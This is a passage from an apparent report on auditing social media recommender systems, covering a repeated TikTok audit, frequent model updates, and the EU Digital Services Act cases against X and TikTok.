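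After auditing TikTok, Mosnar and colleagues requested their test accounts' records under privacy law. The records suggested that in some scenarios the recommender hadn't used the accounts' likes and follows. The follow button on TikTok's website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. An auditor who saw only the feeds might have concluded that following a creator has little effect on recommendations. Comparing test accounts with data from real users is one safeguard, because a platform can't easily treat its real users as a special case.

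Mosnar and colleagues mainly aimed to repeat earlier audits of TikTok, one of them more than three years old. This took five months and about nine person-months, because the website had changed and the old code no longer ran properly. An earlier audit had found that following an account had the strongest effect on the feed, but in early 2025 video watch time did. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the videos on the platform and parts of the audit method had also changed. Mosnar and colleagues also found that measuring personalisation differently could produce completely different findings from the same data.

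LinkedIn's engineers have updated their model every day. At that rate, a platform would replace its model about 150 times during a five-month audit. Findings about the objective, such as the weight given to a reply, should hold until the platform changes that weight, but findings about the trained model's predictions may be out of date after the next update.

A platform could make audit results last longer by keeping copies of old models and a fixed sample of old posts. Suppose angry posts fill 20% of the top places when last year's model ranks last year's posts, 22% when this year's model ranks the same posts, and 30% when it ranks this year's posts. The new model then accounts for 2 percentage points of the increase and the new posts for 8. The posts may have become angrier because of the ranking or because of the news, and an auditor would still need one of the producer-side or market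 designs to tell which.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including their recommender systems. They must do this every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Under Article 37 they must pay for an independent audit every year, and they may not hamper or unduly influence it. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks, and a wider group access to public data.

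The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025. Jahangir (2025) reports in *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown* that X had to pay €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks, its inadequate advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. The decision also describes how X ranks replies. Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that paying subscribers' replies rank higher, and that more expensive subscriptions bring a bigger boost. Creators can therefore raise the ranking of their replies by buying a subscription.

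In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix problems with its archive and data access. Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* that approved researchers will get free API access and that X will stop prohibiting them from collecting public data automatically. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had considered the plan and its audit measures insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Better access to public posts would help researchers follow what producers make over time, but it wouldn't show them how X ranked those posts. A separate investigation, which includes X's recommender systems, was still open that month, according to dawn.fi's *X taipui EU:n ehtoihin sakkojen jälkeen*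 (2026).

The Commission's case against TikTok deals most directly with ranking. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that the "For You" feed breaks the law by leading users to more and more of the same harmful material, such as videos about sadness or body image. It found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed this risk. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists changes the Commission suggested, including giving more weight to users' stated preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, and regularly testing the algorithm. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), this was the fifth time the Commission had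 accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, and it had not yet fined the company. TikTok can still respond or offer remedies, but a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Creators would adapt to these changes too. A test on a small share of users could therefore show that the new feed is less repetitive with today's videos, but not that it would still be less repetitive with the videos creators would make a year later.

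No provision of the Act explicitly requires a platform to measure how ordinary producers respond to its ranking. Article 34 requires platforms to consider how intentional manipulation of the service, including inauthentic or automated use, affects systemic risks. That would cover a network of fake accounts like the one Romanian intelligence described. It wouldn't obviously cover a party that writes angrier posts under its own name because they rank higher. A regulator could argue that Article 34 covers this too, since platforms must assess how the design of their recommender systems influences systemic risks, and that design can influence them by changing what people post. The Commission's findings against X and TikTok don't test this argument, because they mainly concern users' experience and access to data.
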